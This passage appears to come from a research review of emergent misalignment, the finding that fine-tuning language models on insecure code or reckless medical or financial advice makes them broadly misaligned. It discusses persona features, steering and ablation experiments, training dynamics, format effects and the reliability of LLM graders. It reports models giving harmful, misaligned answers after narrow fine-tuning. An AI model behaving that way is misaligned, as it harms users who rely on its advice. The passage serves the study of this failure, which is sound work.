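Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect is consistent only above 200 billion weights. That may hold for insecure code with their training recipe, but it is false as a general rule, since Vetter and colleagues' models were far smaller. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 of their models became more misaligned. They also cite Chua and colleagues, who found no misalignment from insecure code in Qwen3-32B but a misalignment rate of about 42% from medical data.

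Part of the medical effect may be ordinary learning, because many of the test questions concerned safety and harm. Only 7 of the 12 models also became less truthful on a separate test. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) handled this problem by removing test questions from the area a model was trained on. They compared eight open models on 13 datasets, with one seed, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of bad behaviour could differ greatly in which kinds had increased.

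The result of the educational control has also failed to repeat in at least one model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, trained the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on both kinds of code. Misalignment was 1.8% to 5.2% after ordinary insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, the reverse of the original order. In the calculated first training step, ordinary insecure code did shift the model slightly more towards harmful answers, as expected, but this difference did not show up in the answers after 375 steps.

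### Does fine-tuning strengthen a persona?

The most developed explanation is that a model learns to represent many kinds of speaker, including malicious ones, from its original training text. Training on bad examples strengthens a malicious persona, which affects answers on every subject.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning and identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most effective one a toxic persona. Adding its direction to the original model's activity produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed them.

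Vetter and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment in their four open models. About 20% of the features they selected could cause misalignment. One in Gemma 3 raised the rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Features drawn at random from those that had changed most during fine-tuning almost never had this effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. But the features that caused the most misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not reliably suppress it in the fine-tuned versions, so a feature that can produce the behaviour is not always the one responsible for it after fine-tuning.

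Nadaf tested whether training needs the persona. The experiment had these steps:

1. Give the untouched model identical answers to read, once with an instruction that the speaker is reckless and once that the speaker is cautious.
2. Record how the model's internal activity differs between the two, and find the main directions of that difference.
3. Fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activity.

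Removing the persona directions reduced misalignment from 27.7% to zero across three seeds. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference, and adding the persona directions to the untouched model produced misalignment of up to 45.4%. This is strong evidence that the directions matter, but removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show that the persona causes the model to generalise a behaviour it would otherwise have learned narrowly. All of these results also come from one model.

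The Alignment Forum replication suggests instead that fine-tuning damages the controls developers had added, leaving an unfiltered model. Wang and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of this explanation. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It was not broadly misaligned at the start, but training on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the ordinary version became. The explanation could still be partly right, because the model without safety training had learned to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuning may have weakened that.

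### Is the broad lesson easier to learn?

A model trained on bad medical advice could fit the data by learning to give such advice, or by learning to be harmful in general. Another explanation is that training favours the general solution because it is easier to reach or needs smaller changes to the weights. This explanation is compatible with the persona account, since an existing persona could make the general solution easy.

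*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues investigated ways to avoid broad misalignment by adding a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from a reference. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues instead varied the learning schedule without such a penalty. They found no good solution that kept the model better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Their search could have missed one, but the result suggests that ordinary training doesn't easily find a narrow solution.

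The order of learning complicates this account. Schreiber and Goldstein's models that became misaligned when trained on insecure code mostly learned the coding task first. On average, they had learned 93% of it at the last checkpoint before the misalignment became significant. With medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 39% of training progress on average.

Late misalignment is consistent with the explanation if "easier" means a smaller change to the weights. In Varma and colleagues' account of grokking, for example, the more efficient circuit forms more slowly. To test the claim, researchers would have to choose a measure of ease in advance, then use it to predict which datasets and models will show broad misalignment.

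### Effects of format and length

Some apparent changes in a model's character depend on the format of the text. The Decoder reports that Betley and colleagues' models gave more misaligned answers when they had to respond in code format. Domingues and colleagues cite work by Dickson that also found the rate of misaligned answers to be highly sensitive to response format.

Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the persona features, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Malicious content alone was not enough, so either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style must have contributed.

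Answer length can mislead in the other direction, by making recovery from misalignment look too easy. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to realign it, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model a second time.

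Wang and colleagues reported that 200 good examples fully reversed misalignment in GPT-4o. That result came from a different model and different data, so it may still be right, but it needs to be repeated with matched lengths. Rao and colleagues also checked whether a sudden turn in the direction of the fine-tuned weights is an internal sign of misalignment, as had been proposed. A turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in the later ones, even though the model's behaviour changed again. This sign is much less dependable than the persona features.

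### Closed models and automated graders

GPT-4o is a closed model, so outsiders can fine-tune it only through OpenAI's service. They can't inspect its weights, save checkpoints or repeat Wang and colleagues' search for features. If OpenAI withdraws the version used in the original experiment, nobody outside the company can repeat that experiment. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't test early stopping on GPT-4o, so they lowered the learning rate instead, which reduced the alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56. When they correlated model size with misalignment, they had to use an outside estimate of 200 billion weights for GPT-4o.

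Open models avoid these obstacles, but nearly every study of emergent misalignment uses another language model to grade the answers. In the usual method, the grader scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence rule excludes gibberish, but it also discards more answers from damaged models. In Vetter and colleagues' security runs, up to 18% of the misaligned models' answers were incoherent, compared with at most 8% for the models trained on good answers.

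The choice of grader and cutoff can change the result. Domingues and colleagues cite Gupta and colleagues, who scored identical answers with different graders and thresholds and got substantially different rates. Nadaf found that one grader used only about ten distinct alignment scores, so the rate at a cutoff of 30 mostly depended on how often the grader gave one particular score. A cutoff can turn a small shift in scores into a large change in the reported rate, as with sudden gains on benchmarks.

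Consistency is not enough to show that a grader is right. Schreiber and Goldstein's grader gave the same score 94% of the time when it graded an answer twice, but its agreement with a grader from another company was only moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Small question sets add more uncertainty. Vetter and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each of eight questions, or 240 per model. If all the answers were independent, a rate of 20% would have a standard error of 2.6 percentage points. But if the rate varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is about 7 points when the eight questions are used to estimate the rate for questions in general. Sampling more answers to the same eight barely reduces it.

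A rate of misaligned answers of 35% in one paper and 20% in another doesn't establish that the first model is more misaligned. Comparisons within a study are safer if both models answer the same questions and have the same grader. Domingues and colleagues also use two graders from different families and check whether the ranking of models changes with the cutoff. Publishing the models' answers would let other groups grade them again, even after a closed model is no longer available.
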